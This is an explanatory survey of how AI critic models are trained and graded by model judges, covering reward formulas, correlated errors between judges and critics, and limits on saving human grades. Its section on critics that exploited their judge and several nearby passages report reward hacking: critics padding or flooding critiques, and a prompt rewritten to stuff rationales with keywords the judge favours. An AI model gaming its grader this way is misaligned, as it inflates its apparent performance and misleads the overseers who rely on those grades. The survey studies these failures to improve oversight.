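The format term is 1 if the critique contains the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. This is the reward that a critic can earn in full with invented flaws. The researchers dealt with the problem in four steps:

1. They trained a first version of the critic with this reward.
2. Mathematicians read its critiques and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
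3. The researchers trained a judge to analyse critiques and predict those grades, using the same kind of reward.
4. They trained the critic with a new reward that includes the judge's grade.

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × judge's grade

The judge gives a critique 0 if all the flaws it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, the critique gets 1, unless it is badly expressed or the score it assigns doesn't match the flaws, in which case it gets 0.5. The rubric requires the judge to ignore praise, and to accept a critique that reports no flaws even if the proof has obvious errors.

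Suppose the clay recipe were a proof with an expert score of 0. The three critiques from the first section would earn these rewards:

| Critique | Score term | Judge's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soda critique | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Water critique | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The water critique would get full marks on the score term alone, and the praise would get full marks on the judge's grade alone. When the two are multiplied, neither gets full marks.

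The new reward still gives the critic a reason to leave out flaws it is unsure about, because the judge penalises invented flaws but not missed ones. Suppose a critic has found a fatal flaw and suspects a second, with a 70 per cent chance of being right. Reporting only the first earns 1. Reporting both earns 1 if the suspicion is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, or 0.85 on average.

On proofs kept out of training, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic predicted the expert scores as accurately as before. However, the judge gave these grades, and the critic had been trained to raise them. The critic may have invented fewer flaws, reported fewer doubtful ones or learned what the judge overlooks. Its steady accuracy shows only that it didn't stop finding fault altogether. The mathematicians who graded the early critiques could have shown which explanation was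 right by grading a sample of the later ones, but the researchers report no such check.

DeepSeek then used the critic's scores to train a model that writes proofs. When this prover had to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. Its reward therefore included a grade for self-criticism:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × judge's grade)

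A prover that writes a worthless proof but accurately describes its flaws scores 0.24, while one that calls the same proof correct scores zero. Mathematicians confirmed that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is independent evidence that the whole system works, but the judge's contribution is unknown because the researchers don't compare the system with one trained without the judge's grades.

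The judge also helped to replace the experts who scored proofs. For each new proof, the critic wrote many critiques, and the judge made several assessments of each critique that reported flaws. If enough of the critiques that gave the proof the lowest score passed a majority of their assessments, that score became the proof's label. If the judge upheld none of the reported flaws, the label was 1. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no figures. In those rounds, the "expert score" in the critic's reward came from the critic and the judge, which raises a question of circularity, discussed in the next section.

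### Judges with human notes

The judge in *AdvancedMathBench* sees an expert's notes on the proof, so a critic can't earn a high grade just by sounding plausible. The researchers trained one version of their critic with a reward for the verdict alone and another with the judge's four-level grade, which also covers the reasons. They tested both on 94 proofs kept out of training, then added further improvements one at a time. These are the results in per cent, where balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns:

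| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Plus more annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Plus more valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Plus eight unanimous verdicts | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

The test compares the critics' verdicts with expert labels and doesn't use the judge's grades, so it is better evidence than DeepSeek's rise from 0.85 to 0.96, though it doesn't measure whether the critics' reasons improved. The gain of 4.8 percentage points is also small, since it would amount to only four or five proofs even if all 94 were invalid. The choice of training examples had a larger effect. The extra annotated proofs were mostly flawed, which made the critic reject too much. Adding about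 1,200 proofs that models had repaired and other models had checked then raised balanced F1 by 12.7 points.

This reward treats uncertain flaws differently from DeepSeek's. Suppose a critic has found the fatal error and suspects an earlier minor one, with a 70 per cent chance that the expert marked it. Reporting the minor error earns 1.0 if the expert marked it and 0.75 if not, or 0.925 on average. Leaving it out earns 0.825 on average, because missing a marked error now lowers the reward. But a critic that rejects a bad proof for entirely false reasons still earns 0.5, while DeepSeek's reward would give it nothing.

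Lucky verdicts are an even bigger problem when a critic only has to say which of two answers is better, since guessing is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied such critics on general chat questions. Among cases where the critic chose the right answer, the critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a seven-billion-parameter critic. A model graded the critiques by comparing them with human ones, so some that it counted as flawed may have made valid points that the human left out.

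The researchers checked several ways of grading the reasons against human labels for 49 critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73 per cent of the critiques without a reference and 92 per cent when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49 and 86 per cent. They chose GPT-5 mini with human critiques to provide this reward:

- 0 for choosing the wrong answer
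- 1 for choosing the right one
- up to 1 more if the critique's main points match the human's with an F1 above 0.5

After about 70 training steps, critics with this reward did consistently better than critics rewarded only for their choice. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a small model to predict the reward where there was no human critique. They had to keep updating this model during training because it became inaccurate as the critic's writing changed. A fixed judge could become inaccurate for the same reason.

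### Boxes in place of explanations

A critic of images can mark the faulty area with a box, and a program can grade the box without a judge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, compared boxes with written explanations. Their critics decided whether an image matched its prompt and, if it didn't, either drew a box around the error or explained it. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, judged whether each explanation meant the same as a reference explanation. The program graded the boxes by their overlap with a reference box:

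overlap score = area shared by the two boxes / total area they cover

If two 10 by 10 boxes overlap by half, they share 50 square units and cover 150 in total, for a score of 0.33.

The two methods produced almost equally accurate critics. One model improved from 0.650 to 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and the other from 0.654 to 0.671 and 0.670. Training with boxes took about a fifth less time per step. The researchers also argue, but don't test, that boxes prevent "reward hacking", in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. The similar scores are no evidence that the critics with written explanations were exploiting their judge. A box also doesn't show why the critic marked something as wrong, so if the prompt asks for a glass and the image shows a cup, a critic that boxes the cup because of its colour gets full credit.

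Their second experiment is relevant to any reward that, like DeepSeek's, multiplies the score for the verdict by the score for the reasons. A critic trained this way gets useful feedback on its reasons only when its verdict is right. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if verdicts are right with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of this feedback is at most p times what it would be with separate rewards. At 65 per cent accuracy, the ratio is therefore at least 35 per cent lower. Training verdicts and reasons on separate examples raised the two critics' scores slightly, from 0.661 to 0.668 and from 0.671 to 0.680, but both got worse at checking mazes. Separate rewards are safe here because the examples for locating faults contain only faulty images, so a critic can't gain by reporting no faults.

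### Judging as practice material

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used grades of critiques, but not as a reward. They fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to imitate 414,890 model-written examples, including 236,360 critiques of proofs and 52,016 assessments of critiques. In a separate reinforcement learning run, they largely followed DeepSeek's design but gave the prover's self-criticism a weight of zero, so the reward came only from the proof.

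The fine-tuned model became a much stricter critic. When all eight verdicts on a proof had to be favourable, it accepted 4.5 per cent of incorrect proofs, compared with 31.6 per cent for the original model. But it also rejected 69.1 per cent of correct proofs, up from 22.8 per cent. Three other models labelled the proofs as correct or incorrect. Since assessments of critiques made up an eighth of the training examples, the strictness may have come from the other examples.

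### One model in three roles

An earlier method used a single model as author, critic and judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and 11 critiques of each answer, each with a score out of 5. The average scores determined which answers it should learn to prefer. The model then took the answer whose scores varied most, compared the critiques of that answer two at a time, and learned to prefer the best critique to the worst. The only human grades used in training were rankings of some answers at the start.

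The researchers found position bias and length bias in the model's grading of its own critiques. To correct for position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and gave less weight to wins from the favoured position. If the critique shown first won 70 per cent of comparisons, a win in first place counted 0.3 and a win in second place 0.7. Length bias made the preferred critiques longer on average than the rejected ones. To stop the model from becoming steadily wordier, the researchers discarded pairs in which the preferred critique exceeded a length limit.

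The scoring of answers also had a length bias, which in earlier work had made answers longer with every round. The researchers therefore treated the top-scoring answers as equal and chose the shortest. For example, if scores ran from 1 to 5 and the top quarter of that range counted as equal, an answer with a 4.1 would beat a longer one with a 4.9.

After four rounds of training, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. A version not trained on its own critiques reached 35.5 per cent. This suggests that grading critiques helped, but AlpacaEval measures the model's answers, not its critiques, and a GPT-4 model judges those answers. In addition, the researchers trained on pairs of critiques in only the first two rounds.

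### How a small bias becomes a habit

DeepSeek and the *AdvancedMathBench* team both trained their critics with an algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of outputs for the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a critic writes four equally good critiques, and the judge gives three of them 0.80 and the fourth, which has an extra paragraph of padding, 0.82. The padded critique's reward is 0.015 above the mean and the standard deviation is 0.0087, so its advantage is 0.015 / 0.0087, or 1.7. If the fourth critique were far better than the rest and the rewards were 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, its advantage would also be 1.7. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so when the critiques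 are otherwise equal, a tiny bias in the judge affects training as much as a real improvement does.

The effects of the judge's bias also accumulate over training. If 5 per cent of a critic's critiques contain padding and each round of training raises the odds of padding by a fifth, the share will reach 67 per cent after 20 rounds. Random errors by the judge matter less, because they favour padding in some groups and penalise it in others. With coarse grades such as 0, 0.5 and 1, the bias raises a padded critique's chance of a higher grade only slightly, but it still favours padding in every round. The critic's average grade rises throughout, so the training record appears to show progress.

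### Critics that exploited their judge

In the clearest documented case, Wang and colleagues found that some critics trained on human critiques flooded their output with criticisms and some repeated the same one. A reward for recall encourages flooding because it doesn't penalise extra claims. In the test on 49 critiques, recall over all the human's points was the most accurate measure, at 94 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers still chose F1, partly because recall tended to lead to reward hacking. A measure can therefore match people's judgements of existing critiques well but be a poor target for training critics.

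A critic can exploit a judge even when the critic's weights don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on agents that improve themselves, describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's prompt to raise its grades. The judge's grades depended heavily on certain keywords in the model's rationales. The program changed the prompt so that every rationale began with a standard preamble full of those words, which raised the grades without adding any content. Earlier checks had also overstated the judge's reliability. It agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 code repositories.

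*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) shows how hard it can be to remove such habits. The researchers used a three-billion-parameter judge to train models to write conversational replies. The models learned to write overlong replies, repeat recent lines word for word and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but introduced others. A critic could use a similar trick, listing every fault an answer might have.

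All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the training. A second judge can therefore serve as a check. If a critic's grades from the training judge rise but its grades from the second judge do not, the critic is probably exploiting the training judge. The check fails if both judges have the same weakness.

### Whether a better judge trains a better model

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues used two judges to train small models to answer medical and scientific questions. The stronger judge was less accurate when it gave 0 to 10 scores than when it gave true-or-false verdicts, but the models trained on its scores did better than those trained on its verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.557 to 0.589, and most were below 0.01.

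The researchers think the finer scale helps because it produces fewer ties. In their example, six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. If all eight rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore be more useful if it separates the answers.

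Accuracy and usefulness did go together in another test. Judges that gave their verdict before their critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings and produced the best models in 12 of 16. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can be misled by its own mistakes when it writes its critique first.

These models wrote answers rather than critiques, and no person graded the answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave the final scores and had also helped supply the labels used to measure the judges' accuracy. But the problem of ties also applies to critics. If a critic writes 16 critiques of a proof and the judge gives them all 0.5, GRPO can't favour the one with the fewest invented flaws. A finer scale might separate them, but it would also reflect the judge's small preferences for length or style, which GRPO would then amplify.

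## Is it circular to grade critics with similar models?

In the last two rounds of DeepSeek's training, the critic learned to predict scores that came from the critic itself and its judge. Arrangements like this invite a charge of circularity. The charge is separate from self-preference, since a judge with no favourites can still pass a bad critique if it misunderstands the answer in the same way as the critic. The argument has three premises:

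1. To grade a critique without a reference, a judge must know whether the answer has the flaws that the critique reports or leaves out.
2. Similar models miss the same flaws.
3. When the critic and the judge make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so nothing flags it.

If all three hold, the critic's grades are most inflated on the answers where it fails.

### How shared errors inflate a grade

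Suppose 100 answers contain one flaw each. The critic misses 30 of the flaws, and the judge would also miss 30 if it reviewed the answers alone. If their misses are independent, the judge misses 30 per cent of the 30 flaws the critic missed, which is 9, and detects the other 21. If 24 of the flaws they miss are the same, the judge detects only 6 of the flaws the critic missed.

The judge can only count the 70 flaws it knows about. Its estimate of the critic's recall is therefore the share of those 70 that the critic reported:

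| Flaws that both miss | Critic's omissions that the judge notices | Judge's estimate of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (independent) | 21 | 49/70 = 70% |
| 24 | 6 | 64/70 = 91% |
| 30 (complete overlap) | 0 | 70/70 = 100% |

The critic's true recall is 70 per cent in every row. A judge that misses many flaws can still estimate this correctly if its misses are independent of the critic's, because the flaws it finds are then a fair sample of all of them. A judge that misses fewer flaws can give a less accurate estimate. If it misses only 20 of the 100 flaws, but the critic misses all of those too, it will estimate the critic's recall at 70/80, or 88 per cent.

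In the middle row, the inflation comes entirely from the 24 answers where both models miss the flaw. The critic marks each of these answers correct, and the judge passes the critique. Shared mistakes can also lead the judge to accept invented flaws. If the critic and the judge both overlook the cup of water in the clay recipe, the judge will accept the water critique.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

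The first premise is too strong if it means that the judge must be able to find each flaw unaided. A judge that had overlooked the words "baking powder" could still confirm the soda critique by comparing two ingredients. An expert's notes make the task even easier, and such notes are how a weak prover could grade critiques of proofs in VerifierBench.

Recognition isn't always easy, though. In *No Free Labels*, the GPT-4o judge agreed with experts much less on questions it couldn't answer itself, even though it saw a right and a wrong answer side by side.

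Recognising reported flaws also doesn't help the judge detect omissions, because a critique that leaves out a flaw gives the judge nothing to confirm. Recognition can even raise the judge's estimate of recall. Suppose the judge confirms every real flaw the critic reports. If their misses are independent, the judge ends up with a list of 91 flaws, the 70 it found itself and the 21 that only the critic found. The critic reported 70 of the 91, so the judge estimates the critic's recall at 77 per cent instead of the correct 70. If both miss the same 24 flaws, the estimate is 70/76, or 92 per cent. Such a judge may measure precision well but still overstate recall.

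### How often models make the same mistakes

In an early measurement, reported in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models attempted more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. If they had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23 per cent would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent.

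*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

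Models from the same company made more of the same mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with about 2 points more agreement on wrong answers. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was 13.5 points higher. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy had the smallest association, at about 5 points, compared with 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared architecture.

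Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

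The most direct evidence on recent judges comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their judges chose between two answers, and the researchers measured the correlation r between the judges' errors on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels the better answer. If r applied to the critic and judge above, the judge would notice 21 × (1 − r) of the critic's 30 omissions:

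| Models compared | Error correlation | Omissions noticed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 21 |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 20 |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 13 |
| Frontier models from different providers | 0.42 | 12 |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 9 |

On this evidence, choosing a frontier judge from another company hardly reduces shared errors. A small open-weight judge shares far fewer errors but makes many more of its own. The open-weight judges were right on 66 per cent of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 per cent. Adding the open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models roughly doubled the panel's independent information, but the enlarged panel's majority vote was right on 91.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

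Mistakes in the labels could account for some of the correlation. Suppose that 3 per cent of the labels are wrong, and that two judges each err independently on 5 per cent of pairs. When a label is wrong, both judges will usually disagree with it and be counted as making the same error, so their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels at random and found little effect, but they tested only the open-weight judges, which make so many real errors that a few bad labels change little. Bad labels could matter much more for judges that are right 92 per cent of the time.

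Judges can also appear to err together because raters followed an unwritten rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists this as one possible cause of the errors that language models shared with a different kind of grading model. It also suggests similar training and overly literal reading of the rubric, but its data can't separate these causes.

### Similarity and the judge's grades

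Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity between models affects grades. They measured similarity with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with chance agreement. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they assign to each. Chance agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would reach. For example, two models that are each right 70 per cent of the time on questions with three wrong options would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) / 3 = 52 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

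Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Accurate models tend to resemble a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B).

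Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even across developers. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But the results are correlational, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

All these studies measured wrong answers or wrong choices, not flaws that critics overlooked. The overlap could be smaller for critiques, since a long answer can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. It could also be larger, because two models that overlook a flaw for different reasons still make the same omission.

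### Disagreement and outside evidence

A judge that makes the same mistake as a critic won't catch it. Another judge on a panel may catch it, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much a panel helps. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

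The panel's majority was wrong on 280 items, and at least one judge dissented on 251 of these, or about 90 per cent. But judges also dissented on 430 items where the majority was right, so a person who reviewed every disputed item would have to read 681 of the 1,000. The remaining 29 wrong verdicts were unanimous, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

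Kohli estimates that the nine judges supplied as much independent information as 2.2 would:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between the judges' errors is 0.39. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). Better voting rules closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

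Evidence from outside the models can expose mistakes that every judge misses. For example, researchers can plant errors in the answers, so they know where each flaw is even if no model finds it. They can also measure how often the critic and judge miss the same planted flaws by having the judge review each answer before it sees the critique. But the two may share more misses on natural errors, which may be harder for models to notice than planted ones.

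Matching critiques to the planted errors may still require a judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a small language model decided whether a complaint pointed to a marked passage, and no person audited the scoring. The researchers therefore give more weight to parallel results that don't depend on this model.

Running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Lan and colleagues had models revise answers with no critique, with their own critique or with a reference critique. GPT-4 graded the revisions on language tasks, while known answers and test cases decided whether the maths and coding revisions were correct. These are the averages across models:

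| Critique used | Language tasks, GPT-4's grade out of 10 | Maths and coding, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 14.4% |
| The model's own | 5.48 | 13.0% |
| Reference critique | 7.12 | 43.7% |

The models' own critiques appeared to help on tasks that GPT-4 graded, but not on those checked against known answers or tests. Errors shared by GPT-4 and the models would produce this pattern, but the tasks also differed, and self-critique may work better on language than on maths and coding. Having GPT-4 grade the maths and coding revisions without seeing the answers or test results would show which explanation is right.

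Formal proof gives stronger evidence when available. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, can show that a critic was wrong to call a theorem false. It is less useful for critiques of proofs in ordinary prose, because someone has to translate the proof into formal language first. If a model translates it, the model may repair a gap that the critic was right to report. A failed translation also doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

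Human audits work on any kind of answer, but the auditor has to look for flaws that neither the critic nor the judge mentioned. Those flaws matter most here, and reading only disputed critiques would miss them, so the auditor needs a random sample that includes critiques the judge did not object to.

### Less visible loops

Even when a study uses human grades, the judge's errors can enter through the reference, the human raters or the choice of critic. If a model from the judge's family drafts the reference critique, a flaw that the family tends to miss can be absent from both the graded critique and the reference, and the judge may not notice it either. GPT-4's references in MetaCritique had this weakness, and the "human" scores used to test that method also depended on those references.

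Human editing removes this circularity only where the editors consider more than the model's draft. For some of the scores that served as human judgements in CRITICEVAL, GPT-4 first rated each answer from 1 to 7, and people then reviewed and adjusted the rating. Lan and colleagues tested how closely each critic's scores for the answers matched the adjusted ones. GPT-4-turbo came first on this test too, with a correlation of 63.5 against 58.6 for InternLM2-20B. The paper calls this evaluation "objective" because it needs no judge, but GPT-4's drafts could have influenced the adjusted scores.

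*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* acknowledges a similar problem. Experts scored only 15 of its 54 code repositories, and a model calibrated against the experts labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge in the study came from one model family, so the researchers can't tell which of the faults they found are peculiar to that family.

Grading is also circular when researchers choose a critic with the same judge that later tests it, as happened on a small scale with Shepherd. Suppose several versions of a critic are equally good, but the judge's bias raises or lowers each version's average grade, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest grade among three versions will be about 0.17 points too high on average, and the highest among 20 about 0.37. Testing the winner on new questions won't remove this advantage if the judge's bias stays the same, but using a different judge would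 remove some of it.

DeepSeek's automatic labelling is fully circular, because the critic is trained on labels derived from its own critiques. Having the critic write many critiques of each proof reduces random misses. For example, a flaw that the critic misses 70 per cent of the time would escape eight independent critiques only 6 per cent of the time. But extra critiques don't help with a flaw that the critic never detects. The proof then enters training as correct, and the critic loses reward if it later reports the flaw. DeepSeek's checks against experts limit this risk, but the labels could match expert judgements on most proofs even if the critic consistently misses some kind of flaw.

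A critic may also improve less when it is trained on grades from a similar judge. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved less when the two had made similar errors before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The labels were for ordinary tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for grades of critiques.

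### The ranking in CRITICEVAL

CRITICEVAL combines several of these loops, because GPT-4-turbo drafted the references, judged the critiques and took the test. The main results list 13 of the 35 models:

| Task | GPT-4-turbo | Best other listed model | Revision rate of the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques of single answers | 7.84 | 6.03 (InternLM2-20B) | 25% |
| Comparisons of two answers | 7.89 | 5.76 (Claude-instant-1) | 35% |
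| Corrected answers | 7.69 | 7.72 (Claude-instant-1) | 48% |

GPT-4-turbo's lead of 1.81 points on single answers could be real. It was probably the most capable model on the list, and critics generally improved with size.

Bias in the grading would also put GPT-4-turbo ahead. The reference critiques, which people edited from GPT-4-turbo's drafts, had a fixed score of 8. Where people changed little, a critique close to the original draft would score near 8, and GPT-4-turbo scored 7.84. Other critics could lose points for raising real flaws that the references left out, and the judge might also prefer its own style.

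The differences between tasks don't settle whether the references favored GPT-4-turbo. It had no lead on corrected answers, where people had revised the drafts most, as we would expect if the references were biased. But most models scored close together on that task, perhaps because they all worked from the same reference critiques. GPT-4-turbo's lead was also larger on comparisons than on single answers, although people had revised the comparisons more, which is the opposite of what such a bias would produce.

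The human checks also don't show whether the judge favors critics similar to itself. None of the 450 comparisons and corrections that people graded came from GPT-4-turbo. The test on critiques of single answers included GPT-4 as one of four critics, but the reported correlation combines all four, so it could be high even if the judge gave GPT-4 an extra point. Comparing the judge's average grade for each critic with the human average would be a useful first check, and the researchers already have the grades.

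A fuller test would have experts grade critiques of the same answers by GPT-4-turbo and InternLM2-20B, without knowing which model wrote each critique or seeing any model's draft. If the experts also put GPT-4-turbo about 1.8 points ahead, the lead is real. If they put it only 0.5 points ahead, the other 1.3 points come from the grading method.

To find the source of any bias, researchers could grade the same critiques four times, using each combination of two judges from different families and two sets of references. One set would be GPT-4-turbo's edited drafts, and people would write the other from scratch. If the lead shrinks with the references written from scratch, the drafts helped GPT-4-turbo. If it shrinks with the judge from the other family, GPT-4 probably favoured its own critiques. A lead that remains in all four cases could still reflect errors that both judges share, so this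 design doesn't replace the expert grades.

### How many human grades a judge can save

If a judge's errors overlap with the critics' errors, its ranking of them can be backwards. Suppose a judge misjudges 20 of 100 proofs and grades critics by how often their verdicts match its own. Critic A makes the same 20 errors, critic B makes only 10 of them, and critic C makes none. The judge scores them 100, 90 and 80 per cent, but their true accuracies are 80, 90 and 100 per cent.

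Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens for yes-or-no questions when the models being graded are right on every question the judge gets right. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version in real models, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

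The obvious remedy is to grade a small random sample by hand and use it to correct the judge. One method adds the average difference between human and judge grades to the judge's overall pass rate:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the remaining critiques + average of (human grade − judge grade) on the sample

Dorner and colleagues use a version that gives less weight to the judge when its grades are less informative. They show that no unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average, can do better using only these grades. The judge makes each human grade worth at most this many:

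maximum saving = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between human and judge grades. By the main theorem, ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the evaluated model's true score. The maximum saving is then a factor of 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human grades needed, however many critiques it grades.

The saving is often much smaller. In the earlier table of 100 critiques, 80 deserved to pass and the judge agreed with the human on 80, so the theorem applies. The correlation is 0.25 and the maximum saving is a factor of 1.07, which makes 100 human grades at most as informative as 107. If instead 90 of the 100 critiques are good, and the judge catches all 10 bad ones but wrongly fails 10 good ones, its agreement with the human is 90 per cent and the maximum saving is a factor of 1.8.

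The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each grade is pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give scores between 0 and 1, but only for this correction method.
- The human grades are correct.
- People grade a random sample. Sampling separately from easy and hard cases might save somewhat more.
- The estimate has to be unbiased. Someone willing to accept an unknown bias could use fewer human grades, or none.
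- The judge's agreement with people is no higher than the evaluated model's score.

For critics, the last assumption compares the judge's rate of agreement with people to the share of the critic's critiques that deserve to pass, rather than comparing how well the two models write critiques. If only half of the critiques deserve to pass and the judge agrees with people on 88 per cent, the limit of 2 doesn't apply. A more general limit on the saving is 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the critic's. Here ε is 0.12/0.50, or 0.24, so the limit is 8.3. But if the judge is equally accurate on good and bad critiques, the actual maximum saving is only 2.4.

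The stricter limit matters most for the best critics, whose critiques usually deserve to pass. A judge can still avoid this limit if grading is much easier than the critic's task, as it can be when the judge has an expert's notes.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, not critiques. With pass-or-fail grades, the maximum saving stayed below a factor of 2 except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, even when the judge was better than the model it evaluated.

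The correction also works only if the human grades are independent of the judge. If people edit grades drafted by a model from the judge's family, they may leave its errors in place. The difference between human and judge grades in the sample will then be too small, and the corrected pass rate will keep part of the bias.
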